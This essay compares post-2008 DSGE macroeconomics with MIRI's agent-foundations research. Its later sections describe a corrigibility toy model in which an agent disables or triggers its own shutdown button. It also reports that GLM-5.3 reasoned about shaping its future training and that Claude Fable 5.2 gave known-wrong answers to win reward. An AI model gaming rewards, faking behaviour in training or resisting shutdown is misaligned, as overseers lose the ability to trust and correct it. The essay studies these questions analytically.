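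Both repairs looked reasonable when Le Verrier proposed them. Lakatos called a programme *progressive* if its repairs predict new facts and some of those predictions come true, and *degenerating* if its repairs only explain facts already known. He accepted that a degenerating programme can recover, so he couldn't say when its members should leave. Paul Feyerabend objected that, without a time limit, Lakatos's standard can never establish that anyone should stop.

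In these terms, a *change of topic* means that economists ask new questions but keep both the core and the belt. *Repair within the framework* means that they change the belt by adding a missing mechanism but keep the field's basic method. *Replacement of the framework* means that they give up the core.

It is unclear what belongs to the core of DSGE modelling. Blanchard (2025), in *Convergence?*, describes the method that macroeconomists now share as starting from "some form of" optimising behaviour by people and firms, then adding a list of things that go wrong in markets. He notes that rational expectations was one of the original pillars and that some later progress came from relaxing it. Economists have therefore replaced part of the core if it included rational expectations in 1980, but none of it if the core is only the demand for microfoundations. The second definition fits current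 practice better, since Blanchard says that no theoretical paper can now do without microfoundations, but a research programme is hard to refute if its members can decide afterwards what its core was.

### What economists published

Economists wrote about crises more often from 2008 on. Levy, Mayer and Raviv (2022), in *Economists in the 2008 financial crisis*, searched 14,270 economics and finance working papers issued between 1999 and 2016 by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a network of leading American economists. The share containing the word "crisis" averaged 8 percent up to 2007 and 14 percent from 2008. Because this count includes papers that mention a crisis only in passing, they also used a program that sorts texts into topics by the words that tend to occur together. Nine of its 500 topics concerned crises, and the weight of these topics almost tripled.

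Economists in the NBER's international finance programme were already studying crises before 2008, mostly in emerging markets. Those who specialised in asset prices and corporate finance had hardly mentioned crises until then, and their interest grew the most. Work on two financial practices at the centre of the 2008 crisis, short-term lending against collateral and the bundling of loans into tradable assets, fell sharply from 2013, while work on the recession kept growing.

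Macroeconomics and finance grew closer after the crisis. Thiemann and Priester (2024), in *Bridging the gaping hole*, analysed the contents and citations of more than 69,000 journal papers on macroeconomics and finance from 1990 to 2019. Before the crisis, the two fields were largely separate. Financial economists tended to assume that markets price assets efficiently, and macroeconomists took this as a reason to leave finance out. After the crisis, central banks became responsible for monitoring the whole financial system, and their economists had to advise policymakers on how financial trouble spreads to output and jobs. Thiemann and Priester found that these economists did an unusually large share of the work that created a new subfield, macro-finance, and that central banks were the first to publish much of it.

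Glandon, Kuttner and colleagues (2023), in *Macroeconomic Research, Present and Past*, classified by hand 1,894 articles from ten leading journals, published in nine separate years between 1980 and 2018. The DSGE share rose throughout, from zero in 1980 to nearly half in 2016–18.

Nearly half of the articles built around theory in seven of the ten journals used a DSGE model. The share of all research is smaller because many articles contain no theoretical model. About 240 of the 638 articles classed as macroeconomics in 2016–18, or 38 percent, used a DSGE model, based on the counts that Glandon and colleagues give for all ten journals.

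Glandon and colleagues also counted articles with a financial friction or a financial intermediary such as a bank. The share was 26 percent in 1980, 17 percent in 1990 and 42 percent in 2016–18. Their text gives these as shares of all articles, but according to the note under their chart they are shares of theoretical articles only. If the note is right, the last figure is closer to 30 percent of all articles. Either way, the share rose a great deal after the crisis, although interest had begun to recover by 2000. Glandon and colleagues use the pre-crisis articles to answer critics who say that macroeconomists ignored finance. This is a fair answer about the journals, but the benchmark model of 2007 still had no financial sector.

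Other parts of the belt changed as well:

| Share of articles, in percent | 1990 | 2000 | 2006–10 | 2016–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models of the whole economy with slow-moving prices or wages, market power, or search or information problems | 50 | 68 | 79 | 82 |
| DSGE models in which households differ | 10 | 10 | 15 | 29 |
| DSGE models without rational expectations or with unusual preferences | 30 | 27 | 19 | 25 |
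| Statistical articles using data on individual people, firms or products | 28 | 28 | 41 | 56 |

Models in which households differ became much more common, despite the computational burden that Moll complains about. Models that departed from rational expectations or standard preferences were no more common ten years after the crisis than in 1990.

This looks like repair within the framework, though few of the articles were written as repairs. In Glandon and colleagues' classification, only 7 percent of articles from 2016–18 start from a standard model, show a fact it can't explain and change the model to explain it. Far more, 27 percent, build a model that reproduces chosen features of the data.

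In *The Focus of Academic Economics*, Aigner, Aistleitner and colleagues (2018) found no major change of theory or method in economics as a whole after the crisis. They collected 443,424 articles published between 1956 and 2016, but their test of the crisis's effect compares only 2001–06 with 2008–13, and their keyword analysis covers about 77,000 articles. Thirteen of the 15 most common keywords were the same in both periods. "Financial crisis" rose from 132nd to 12th. Other financial keywords gained too, but the gain disappears without "financial crisis", "liquidity" and "monetary policy".

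Keywords are a crude test of method. A paper labelled "monetary policy" might use a model with or without banks, and the keyword data omit several top journals that don't print keywords. The test also ended early. Aigner and colleagues contrast the recent crisis with the Great Depression, which did change economic theory. But John Maynard Keynes published the book at the centre of that change in 1936, seven years after the crash of 1929. The study's second period ends five years after Lehman failed, so it would have missed a change that took as long.

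The later evidence shows no such revolution either. Glandon and colleagues' sample of articles extends to ten years after Lehman's collapse. In 2025, Blanchard sent questions to 50 prominent macroeconomists and got 27 replies. Seventeen thought that the profession had largely converged on methods and main mechanisms, and six did not. None of them proposed a fundamentally different approach. Blanchard concedes that he asked only mainstream economists, who were the least likely to propose one.

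### Microdata and causal methods

The last row of the table shows the change that could best be called a new way of doing macroeconomics. In 1980 three quarters of statistical articles tracked quantities such as national output over time. By 2016–18 about two thirds used the methods of applied microeconomics, often on records of individual households and firms.

Some of this work estimates causal effects. A recession lowers both house prices and spending, so comparing the two over time doesn't show how one affects the other. Researchers instead look for variation in house prices that is unrelated to the recession. They can do this without a theory of how households plan their lives. Atif Mian and Amir Sufi, for example, used microdata to study subprime lending and the fall in house prices.

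It has a limitation that helps explain why it hasn't replaced DSGE models. Suppose that the change in spending in region $i$, in percent, is

$$\Delta c_i = \beta\,\Delta h_i + \gamma\,\Delta H$$

where $\Delta h_i$ is the change in the region's own house prices and $\Delta H$ is the national change. The second term stands for everything that affects all regions alike, such as a cut in interest rates when the national market falls. Let $\beta = 0.2$ and $\gamma = -0.1$, and suppose that the country has two regions of equal size. House prices fall by 30 percent in one and 10 percent in the other, so the national fall is 20 percent. Spending falls by $6 - 2 = 4$ percent in the first region and by $2 - 2 = 0$ percent in the second.

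A researcher who compares the two regions finds that an extra 20-point fall in prices lowers spending by an extra 4 points, which gives the correct $\beta$ of 0.2. But multiplying $\beta$ by the national fall in prices gives an estimated 4 percent drop in national spending, when the actual drop was only 2 percent. The interest-rate cut helped both regions equally, so comparing them doesn't show its effect. To estimate that effect, the researcher needs some model of the whole economy.

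Economists therefore tend to use the two together, estimating $\beta$ from regional evidence and working out the rest with a DSGE model. According to Blanchard, most macroeconomists see the various empirical methods as complements. Purely causal articles are still rare, making up 5 percent of the total in 2016–18, though they are more common in general economics journals than in specialist ones. Much of the new data is private. Over half of the statistical articles in those years used data that are not freely available, which makes their results hard for others to check.

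### Agent-based models

A real replacement would drop the assumptions that everyone optimises and that markets are in equilibrium, as *agent-based models* do. The modeller writes a program with thousands or millions of simulated households, firms and banks, gives each of them simple rules (a firm might raise its price when its stock runs low) and lets them trade. The agents don't solve for the best plan, and supply doesn't have to equal demand. Booms and slumps can arise from interactions between agents, without an outside shock.

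Glandon and colleagues found 12 agent-based models in the 1,894 articles they reviewed. Eleven appeared in the *Journal of Economic Dynamics and Control* in 2016 and 2017.

The usual complaint about agent-based models is that the modeller can choose any rules at all. Thomas Sargent had the same worry about giving up rational expectations, and in an agent-based model it applies to every rule. A good forecasting record would be one answer, but for a long time these models had none. Sebastian Poledna, Michael Miess, Cars Hommes and Katrin Rabitsch supplied one in *Economic Forecasting with an Agent-Based Model* (2023). They built a model of Austria with millions of agents, set its starting point from national accounts, business records and the census, and forecast data that they had not used to build it. Its forecasts could compete with those of standard statistical and DSGE models.

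That result is respectable for a young method, but it covers only one small economy. Competing with DSGE forecasts of growth and inflation is also not very demanding, given how little those forecasts explained before 2008. A more interesting test would be whether such a model outperforms DSGE models during a crisis, when their forecasts are least accurate.

### Critics and defenders

The harshest critics think repairing the models was the wrong response. Paul Romer, in *The Trouble with Macroeconomics* (2016), complained that in these models, booms and slumps come from shocks nobody can observe. He compared the shocks to phlogiston, the imaginary substance chemists once used to explain fire. Glandon and colleagues quote his description of microfoundations as "facts with unknown truth values".

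In *Where Modern Macroeconomics Went Wrong* (2018), Joseph Stiglitz accepted that macroeconomics needs foundations in people's behaviour, but thought that DSGE modellers had chosen the wrong ones and neglected what economists know about imperfect information. Servaas Storm went further in *Cordon of Conformity* (2021), a response to David Vines and Samuel Wills, who wanted to put models with several possible equilibria inside larger DSGE models. Storm listed ten weaknesses of DSGE models, argued that this proposal would fail because it kept them at the centre, and recommended retiring them.

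Christiano and his co-authors replied to Stiglitz that DSGE modellers had been working on financial frictions and much else that he said was missing. They admitted that modellers had played down finance before the crisis, and said this was because postwar recessions in the United States and western Europe had not seemed closely tied to financial trouble. This explanation is honest, but it doesn't fully justify the omission, because economists who studied emerging markets had seen plenty of financial crises.

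Ricardo Reis defended the field by pointing to what young macroeconomists were working on, which he found varied and vibrant. He conceded that economists don't know enough about how finance and the wider economy affect each other. In a passage that Thiemann and Priester quote, he says one might argue that economists have filled this hole in their knowledge "with rocks as opposed to diamonds", but not that the hole is empty.

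The two sides are partly talking about different things. Reis and Christiano's group show that the belt has changed a great deal. Romer and Storm object to the core, so adding more frictions would not satisfy them. Stiglitz is in between, because better foundations could count as a repair or a replacement, depending on how much they changed.

In *On the Future of Macroeconomic Models* (2018), Blanchard tried to settle the dispute by distinguishing five kinds of model, each with its own purpose. Foundational models make a deep theoretical point. DSGE models explore how several distortions interact. Policy models fit the data closely enough to help governments choose policies. Toy models give a quick first answer. Forecasting models should be judged only by their forecasts, whether or not they are based on theory.

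His 2025 paper is blunter about the simplest DSGE model, which has three equations. He calls two of them, the equations for household spending and for how firms set prices, "obviously false". He still wants to keep the model, preferably with better equations, as a base to which economists can add banks, short-sighted households or a second country. For a fast answer, he would use the simpler models he teaches to undergraduates.

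This division of labour is sensible and would free forecasters from having to justify every equation. But if a DSGE model forecasts badly, its modeller could excuse the failure by saying that the model was only for exploring, much as Musgrave's economist turned a claim about real economies into a first approximation. The proposal works only if modellers say what a model is for before they see how it performs. *Evolutions and Contradictions in Mainstream Macroeconomics*, a critical study of Blanchard's career, finds his rethinking since the crisis interesting but theoretically contradictory, with few consequences for policy so far.

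### The inflation of 2021–22

Edge and Gürkaynak had expected the next business cycle to be the real test of the repaired models. That cycle included a pandemic, disrupted supply chains and a war. Inflation began to climb in 2021 and peaked in mid-2022, and central banks largely failed to forecast the rise.

The Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve who had helped invent the financial accelerator, to review its forecasting. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, compared its record with those of other central banks. The table gives the typical error, in percentage points, of forecasts of inflation one year ahead:

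| | 2015–19 | Spring 2021 to autumn 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | 0.64 | 4.60 |
| European Central Bank | 0.67 | 4.99 |
| Sweden | 0.38 | 5.01 |
| Canada | 0.41 | 3.07 |
| Norway | 1.02 | 3.63 |
| New Zealand | 0.65 | 4.22 |
| Outside forecasters of UK inflation | 0.62 | 4.67 |

A central bank's forecasting accuracy before the pandemic was a poor guide to its accuracy during the surge, so anyone who picked a forecaster in 2019 on its recent record could easily have picked the wrong one. Sweden's central bank had the smallest errors before the pandemic and the largest during the surge, while Norway's had the largest before and the second smallest during. However, Canada's did well in both periods, and six banks are too few to prove much.

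The errors don't show that DSGE models in particular were to blame. Norway and New Zealand use DSGE models as their central models. Canada uses a *semi-structural* model, which is partly guided by theory, but not all of its equations are derived from people's decisions. Canada's errors were smaller, but its economy faced different shocks. British gas prices rose by 520 percent between the start of 2021 and August 2022, and no model of households and firms could have predicted the invasion of Ukraine.

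The Bank of England's DSGE model, COMPASS, contributed little to the forecast by then. It remained the official benchmark, but the staff had stopped using it to predict the effects of a change in interest rates, one of the main things a central bank needs a model for. They relied on other models and their own judgement. According to Bernanke, perhaps the most important remaining use of COMPASS was to combine these inputs and make sure that the accounts added up.

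Two faults in COMPASS, the Bank of England's central model, are relevant to the earlier dispute. It still had no detailed financial sector more than a decade after Lehman collapsed. It also assumed that people always expect inflation to be 2 percent in the long run, so inflation in the model was bound to return to target. This assumption is odd in a model with rational expectations, and it left COMPASS open to the Lucas critique.

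The Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review of its forecasting* suggests that the Bank first thought the rise in inflation was temporary probably because it had too much faith in "anchored" expectations. Members of its policy committee came to believe that wages were responding to inflation more strongly and for longer than the models allowed, so they adjusted the forecasts by hand. But inflation fell quickly after the middle of 2022. The Bank may have been wrong about how high inflation would go and how long it would last, but roughly right that people had not lost faith in the inflation target.

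After Blanchard presented his 2025 paper, Kristin Forbes raised economists' failure to foresee the 2008 crisis and the inflation that began in 2021. According to the NBER's summary of the discussion, Blanchard admitted that macroeconomists had largely missed the crisis, but said that some had correctly anticipated the inflation. He and Lawrence Summers had warned in February 2021 that American relief spending was too large for the amount of slack in the economy. Their argument needed only rough arithmetic and an old-fashioned link between slack and inflation, which supports Blanchard's case for simple models. But Bernanke and Blanchard found in 2023 that most of the early rise in inflation came from energy and food prices and from shortages, so the warning had been partly wrong about the cause.

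Noah Smith, who became known as a blogger for attacking macroeconomic theory, argues in Noahpinion's *Twilight of the economists?* that textbook macroeconomics fitted the later inflation far better than it fitted the 2008 crisis. This is plausible as far as explaining the inflation goes, since scarce goods and strong demand raise prices in every textbook. It is harder to call the new DSGE models a success in Lakatos's sense, because economists had repaired them to deal with a banking crisis, and the next large shock was to energy and supply.

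Bernanke recommended that the Bank replace or at least thoroughly revamp COMPASS. He left open whether the new model should be a DSGE model, and pointed out that central banks had succeeded with both kinds. He said it should include detailed models of finance, housing and energy, and should base expectations on evidence rather than assume that they stay at the target. The Bank of England (2024) committed to acting on all 12 of his recommendations.

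### Sound method or professional incentives

Journals continued to publish work based on DSGE models through two large forecasting failures. This may be because the models were the best tool available, or because economists' careers depend on using them.

Some of the evidence of professional pressure comes from people who like the models. As early as August 2008, Blanchard wrote that the field "suffers from extremism and herding", though he did not think this was deadly. In 2025 he complained of "DSGE imperialism", meaning that some journal editors expect every paper on a particular mechanism to model the whole economy, even when studying the mechanism alone first would be better. Romer thought that macroeconomists were too loyal to the leaders of their field to say when those leaders were wrong. One anonymous respondent to Blanchard's survey described the profession as "complacent in a consensus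 methodology", like physics in the late nineteenth century, when Mercury's orbit was still unexplained.

Pressure to conform doesn't prove that the method is bad. Korinek points out that a shared framework becomes more useful as more people adopt it, which would create the same pressure around a good method. The lack of a rival is also weak evidence for DSGE models, as long as hardly anyone can build a career on an alternative. The dozen agent-based articles could mean that the approach is weak or that editors rejected it. Submission records and referee reports would help show which explanation is right.

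Glandon and colleagues found that 32 percent of macroeconomics articles in 1990 set out to test an economic theory against data in a way that could refute it, compared with no more than 10 percent in 2016–18. They think this neglect suggests a lack of interest in whether the microfoundations are true. Economists can reasonably reply that clean tests are hard to find, because almost everything in an economy affects everything else, and that every model is only an approximation anyway, but a theory that few people test will survive even if it is wrong.

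Another kind of evidence is which models people use when they have to answer for their errors. A central bank has to explain its forecast misses to parliament and the press, whereas an academic can publish a model that forecasts badly. If DSGE models flourished in journals and disappeared from central banks, incentives would be the better explanation. The Bank of England's experience with COMPASS seems to fit this pattern, and another of Blanchard's respondents calls the models more of a hindrance than a help in practical policymaking. However, the central banks of Norway and New Zealand have kept DSGE models at the centre of their forecasting, and other central banks use them to check their forecasts.

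Bernanke suggested a more direct test for groupthink. If a forecaster's errors come mostly from events that nobody could have predicted, such as a jump in world energy prices, groupthink is probably not the problem. If they come from model faults the staff knew about and never corrected, the institution needs to listen to other points of view. Showing that everyone else made the same mistake doesn't rule out groupthink. The Bank of England's errors had a correlation of 0.97 with those of outside forecasters, which is what one would expect if the inflation was unpredictable, but also if they all thought alike.

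Applying the test requires tracing each error to its source, which the Bank has started to do. It published a *Forecast Evaluation Report* in January 2026, following one of Bernanke's recommendations, and *Learning from forecast errors* (Abiry, Hurley and colleagues, 2026) sets out the technical details of its new approach. *Reactions to the Bernanke Review from Bank of England watchers* (Aikman and Barwell, 2026) reports that outsiders who follow the Bank still think the review left important matters alone. But a regular public record of errors would show whether the same equations keep failing, and how long the Bank keeps using them after they do.

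## Agent foundations: results and predictions

Central banks publish numerical forecasts, so outsiders can compare them with outcomes. Agent foundations has mostly produced theorems and arguments, and its researchers have rarely attached dates or numbers to what they expect from AI. But anyone can check the theorems, and some of the expectations are old enough to compare with what happened.

### The case for theory first

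Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, made the case in a fictional dialogue, *The Rocket Alignment Problem*. It is set in a world whose engineers build powerful rocket-planes but have never discovered the laws of gravity. Alfonso supposes that a pilot who wants to reach the Moon will point the nose at it and steer. Beth, who works at an institute much like MIRI, replies that nobody understands trajectories well enough to know which way to point. Her colleagues are studying a cannonball fired so fast that it circles a perfectly round, airless planet forever. Alfonso objects that real planets have air and mountains. Beth answers that people who can't solve the easy case shouldn't trust their plans for the hard one.

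MIRI had used the comparison before. *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* distinguished getting a rocket off the ground safely, choosing where to land, and working out how to get there, and compared MIRI's research to the last.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) makes a similar argument without the rocket analogy. Building a system that can learn what it needs to achieve a goal in the real world is a hard engineering problem, but they think there is also a problem of working out "what it even means to build a learning agent like that". Part of the difficulty is that a real agent is part of its world. Its model of the world has to fit inside the agent, a small piece of that world, and the agent is made of parts that somebody could modify and that may work against each other.

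Claims about safe designs rely on such notions. For example, "the system would let us switch it off" describes what an agent would do in a situation that may never arise. If nobody can properly define what that means, a design may look safe only because its description is vague.

Critics accept some of this. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* agrees that Newton's mechanics would be very useful for a first trip to the Moon, as would the theory of spacecraft orbits that Samuel Herrick began to develop in the 1930s. But it points out that engineers also had a host of other problems to solve, many of them at least as hard. The analogy also has an unfair advantage because every reader knows that gravity obeys exact laws, but nobody knows yet whether agency does.

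### The five-and-ten problem

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that wants only money chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. It should take the ten, but a sensible-looking agent that knows its own program can end up taking the five.

Suppose the agent decides by searching for proofs. It looks for a proof of some statement of the form "if I take the five I get $x$, and if I take the ten I get $y$". If it finds one in which $x$ is larger than $y$, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. Now consider the statement

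$$S:\quad (A = 5 \rightarrow U = 5)\ \text{ and }\ (A = 10 \rightarrow U = 0)$$

where $A$ is the bill the agent takes and $U$ is the money it gets. The second half looks false, but in logic "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false. If the agent doesn't take the ten, any statement about what follows from taking it is true.

Suppose $S$ has a proof. The agent will find it, see that 5 is more than 0, and take the five. It will then get five dollars, so the first half of $S$ is true. It won't have taken the ten, so the second half is also true. Therefore, if $S$ has a proof, $S$ is true.

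The agent knows its own program, so it can follow this reasoning too. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if a system of mathematics can prove "if $S$ has a proof, then $S$ is true", it can prove $S$ itself. So the agent, given enough time to search, proves $S$ and takes the five, even though it has made no logical mistake and everything it proved is true.

This establishes that a natural way of building a decision-maker fails even when the decision-maker knows everything about its situation. It doesn't establish that any system people build will behave like this, and language models don't choose their words by searching for proofs about their own code. A milder version does affect agents that use probabilities. To judge what the ten is worth, such an agent might calculate

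$$P(U = 10 \mid A = 10) = \frac{P(U = 10 \text{ and } A = 10)}{P(A = 10)}$$

If it is already certain that it will take the five, the bottom of the fraction is zero and the calculation has no answer.

One repair, "playing chicken with the universe", is to make the agent take any action that it can prove it won't take. Then, if its mathematics is consistent, it can't prove that it won't take the ten. The forum post *Two issues with playing chicken with the universe* discusses problems with this repair. Another repair is to have the agent occasionally act at random, so that no action has probability zero. But then it learns only what happens when it acts at random. For example, if a bank closes the accounts of erratic customers, the agent might conclude that withdrawing money gets an account closed, even though a deliberate withdrawal would have been fine.

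MIRI treats the problem as the central example of a wider difficulty with hypotheticals. Its other examples include extortion, coordination, and dealing with copies of oneself. Dealing with copies seemed unusual when MIRI began studying it, but AI companies now run many copies of a model at once.

### Logical induction

Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published the programme's best-known positive result in 2016. It concerns how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved.

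"Logical Induction" describes an imaginary market in which a reasoner sets a daily price, between 0 and 1 dollar, for a share in every mathematical sentence. A share pays one dollar if its sentence is true, and the price is the reasoner's probability that it is. Traders buy and sell at these prices while a slow, reliable process keeps proving theorems.

Let $V_n(W)$ be a trader's net worth on day $n$ if $W$ is the correct list of which sentences are true and which are false. $W$ can be any list that doesn't contradict what the process has proved by that day. A trader *exploits* the reasoner if, across all days and all such lists,

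$$\inf V_n(W) > -\infty \quad\text{and}\quad \sup V_n(W) = \infty$$

A trader exploits the reasoner if its possible gains are unlimited while its possible losses are limited. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader can exploit the reasoner. "Efficient" means that the time the trader needs to compute its trades grows no faster than some fixed power of the day number.

Imagine a reasoner that sets prices for bets on a long series of digits of pi, each too far along to calculate before the bets on it close. It charges 15 cents for a share in any sentence saying that one of these digits is a 7, and each share pays \$1 if the sentence is true. If only a tenth of the digits are 7s, a trader who sells 1,000 shares takes in \$150, pays out about \$100 and keeps about \$50. After 10,000 shares the profit is about \$500, and it keeps growing. The trader can limit its possible losses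 by waiting for old bets to settle before making many new ones. A reasoner that meets the criterion therefore can't keep charging 15 cents. If no quick method can find a pattern in the digits, its price has to approach 10 cents.

Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that a computer program can meet this criterion. Each day the program considers a larger collection of traders and finds prices at which their combined trades make almost no profit, much as an economist finds prices that balance supply and demand. They also proved that any reasoner meeting the criterion has much of what one would want from a good reasoner. Its probabilities converge, and in the limit they are consistent with one another. If someone can quickly write down a series of theorems, the reasoner learns to assign them high probabilities even when the proofs take far longer to find.

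The program is much too slow to use. The theorem describes good reasoning in the long run, but it doesn't specify when the long run begins or guarantee anything about a particular day. If somebody replaced the reasoner's first million days of prices with nonsense, it would still meet the criterion, because a trader can win only a limited amount in a limited time.

It also does not solve the five-and-ten problem. An agent that wrongly expects the ten to be worthless will always take the five, so any bet on what would happen if it took the ten is called off, and no trader can make money by correcting the mistake.

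### Trying to define an agent that accepts shutdown

The 2015 paper *Corrigibility*, by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong, dealt with the more obviously practical question of what an agent would have to want in order to be *corrigible*, meaning that it goes along with its makers' attempts to correct it or switch it off. The paper used a toy problem in which the agent acts, people either press a button or don't, and the agent acts again.

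An AI agent should shut down if someone presses its shutdown button, and it shouldn't try to prevent or cause the press. Any other agents it builds should also obey the button. When the button has not been pressed, the original agent should carry out its task.

The simplest attempt gives the agent one goal if nobody presses the button and another if somebody does:

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses} \\ U_S & \text{if somebody presses} \end{cases}$$

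$U_N$ scores the normal job and $U_S$ scores shutting down. Suppose the agent expects 100 points from the normal job and 10 from shutting down, and there is a one-half chance that someone presses the shutdown button. The agent expects 55 points on average if it leaves the button working and 100 if it disables it, so it disables it. If shutting down were worth 200 points, the agent would press the button itself.

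Armstrong's idea was to compensate the agent for being switched off. When someone presses the button, the agent gets $U_S$ plus an extra amount

$$f(a) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press}, a] - E[U_S \mid \text{press}, a]$$

where $a$ is the agent's first action. In the example the extra is 90 points, so the agent expects 100 whether or not anyone presses. It has no reason to interfere with the button.

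Unfortunately, this gives the agent a new incentive to control when the button is pressed. Suppose the normal job is worth 150 points when demand for the product is strong and 50 when it is weak, and the two are equally likely. The agent could arrange for someone to press the button whenever demand is weak. Then "nobody presses" implies strong demand, so $E[U_N \mid \text{no press}, a]$ rises to 150. The compensation rises to 140, so the agent expects 150 points in every case. It has gained 50 points by having itself switched off half the time, without making anything better.

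One could base the compensation on what the normal job would have been worth in the *same* situation if nobody had pressed. With weak demand that would be 50 points, and the trick would stop working. But the agent would have to know what would have happened if people had acted differently, so this repair needs a theory of hypotheticals, which the five-and-ten problem shows is missing.

Even with perfect compensation, the agent is indifferent to the button, so it won't give up any points to keep the button working. If building a helper without an off switch saves one point, the agent will build it that way. None of the proposals in the paper met all its requirements, and the paper left the problem open.

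These failures rule out particular formulas but don't prove that no formula could work. They also involve an agent that maximises a score its designers wrote down. A trained network has no line of code in which to add a compensation term, so researchers with a complete solution would still have needed a way to build it into the network.

### Is rationality like momentum or like fitness?

Whether more results of this kind would help depends partly on what rationality is like. According to the wiki page *Something like realism about rationality*, Richard Ngo introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018 for a mindset that treats intelligence as more like momentum than biological fitness.

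Physicists can write exact equations for momentum and apply them to any object. Fitness is also an essential concept in biology, but no one can write a simple equation for how fit a particular animal is, because that depends on its whole body, its genes and its environment. Ngo suspected that intelligence was like fitness in this way, since human brains and trained networks are both messy. Ngo later decided that the underlying disagreement was over how much the idealised limiting case of unlimited intelligence can tell us about the AI systems we are worried about.

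Some people replied that fitness was a poor example of something that can't be treated mathematically. Biologists have a large mathematical theory of how populations evolve, although it makes simplifying assumptions such as random mating. Others said that a simple theory can describe a complicated object. A full account of how birds fly would be very complicated, but engineers needed only a little of it to build aeroplanes that fly faster than any bird.

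One argument on Ngo's side was that we shouldn't assume minds become simpler as they become more capable, because better algorithms can be more complicated. The schoolbook method for multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices takes about $n^3$ steps. Another method takes about $n^{2.8}$, and others take even fewer, but these faster methods are more complicated. A defender could answer that a simple theory may describe what all these methods achieve without describing how each one works.

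According to the wiki page, Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety, raised a different objection: a theory of rationality could exist and still be useless for building safe AI. Engineers build in layers, and programmers can ignore the physics of a chip because each layer below them does almost exactly what its description says. An imprecise theory doesn't support such layers because errors compound. If each step of an argument is right nine times in ten, ten steps in a row are all right only about a third of the time. Shah thought that real AI systems would be at least two layers above any theory of rationality and that such theories would always be imprecise.

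According to the same page, Demski thinks that knowing how to build an agent from the ground up would help us predict at least roughly what other AI systems will do. MIRI's claims were also modest. It hoped the theory would help engineers understand their methods, as probability theory does in machine learning.

Ngo has since changed his mind. In a comment on Altair's essay *Agent foundations*, he says he now endorses something very close to rationality realism and wants to treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics.

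I wouldn't give much weight to one person's change of mind, and the three results don't settle the question either. "Logical Induction" proves exact results, but only about behavior in the limit of unlimited computing time. "Corrigibility" addresses a problem closer to what engineers need, but the formulas proposed to solve it kept failing.

### Neither mathematics nor ordinary science

Altair's essay tries to explain why outsiders find agent foundations hard to classify. Pure mathematicians don't have to care whether their axioms describe anything real, but agent foundations researchers want to understand real agents. Scientists usually observe something and look for the laws behind it. Altair argues that with AI we already know the laws, which are the mathematics of computation and the rules by which networks learn, but we don't know what they will lead to.

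Altair compares this with the theory of computation. In 1936, before anyone had built a modern computer, Alan Turing worked out what computers can and can't do, and Altair doubts that experiments helped him much. Nuclear physicists also got reactions and explosions mostly right on the first attempt, as alignment researchers may have to.

Readers objected that Turing was trying to solve a problem in pure logic, so his paper isn't a good example of someone setting out to understand a real phenomenon. They also objected that people remember the theories that turned out to be useful and forget the rest. A defender replied that most experiments are forgotten too, but a researcher whose experiment fails at least learns that something is wrong. Another critic compared the field to string theory, which nobody can test because its subject matter is so remote.

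Altair rejected the comparison, saying that the aim is a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. After a little over three years of work, Altair didn't yet have a theory to test and expected it might take a few more years. The lack of tests so far is therefore not evidence for or against the theory.

One commenter did offer a prediction that had come true. Ideal theories of learning include a method for forecasting any sequence a computer could generate. This method gives more weight to sequences that short programs can generate. The commenter had expected language models to be reasonably good at this kind of forecasting without special training, and they apparently are. But the commenter called the connection very loose and wanted a better example.

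### Goal protection

Theorists have long expected capable agents to protect their goals. In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to protect it, because an agent whose goal changes will stop pursuing the original one. An AI system in training might therefore behave well just to avoid having its goals changed.

Højmark and Newman (2026) of Apollo Research reported something like the first step towards this in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. While reading transcripts of ordinary tests, they noticed that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions would affect future models. For example, it considered that a bad action now might be rewarded and so become more common later. They had not tried to elicit this reasoning, and the tests didn't mention training.

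They call this *update-aware reasoning*. A model would need it to fake good behaviour during training. But GLM-5.3 seemed to treat the goals it was protecting as the ones its developers wanted.

*Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) collects similar cases. GLM-5.3 described resisting shutdown as a pattern that training must not reinforce. Claude Fable 5.2 was given a training question whose published answer it knew to be wrong. It worked out that the wrong answer would probably be rewarded and an honest one penalised, and it sometimes gave the wrong answer to get the score, with an elaborate justification. In these cases, N8 Programs found none of the malice that people expect of a scheming AI.

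Omohundro's argument applies to good goals as much as bad ones, so a model that protects its honesty is evidence for the argument. These examples don't support the separate prediction that a model's goals would be alien or hostile.

According to the theory, agents will protect their goals because doing so helps achieve them. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the reasoning grew out of habits that reinforcement learning had rewarded, such as thinking about how the test works and what will earn a high score. If so, the theorists were right about the behaviour but may have been wrong about its cause. The cause matters to a developer who wants to prevent the behaviour.

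Writing about the prediction may also have helped make it true. N8 Programs quotes GLM-5.3 referring to "P(Doom)", a slang term for the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. Language models learn from text that includes decades of argument about how AI systems will protect their goals, so some of the apparent confirmation could be a model repeating that text. Developers could test this by training a model without such text and checking whether the reasoning still appears.

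In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argues that the leading theorems on a related idea, that agents will seek power, face five challenges.

### How people built AI

MIRI did worse at anticipating what kind of AI would come first. MIRI (2024) acknowledged in its January strategy update that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. The models made those staff think it more plausible that people could build dangerously capable AI with few or no further advances in algorithms. Paul Christiano had already argued in 2016 that this possibility deserved more attention.

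The success of large trained networks hurt the plan for using theorems about agents in general, though it didn't refute any of the theorems. MIRI had hoped that people would understand the principles first and then build a system that followed them. Companies instead trained networks whose inner workings nobody understood, and made them more capable faster than the theory advanced.

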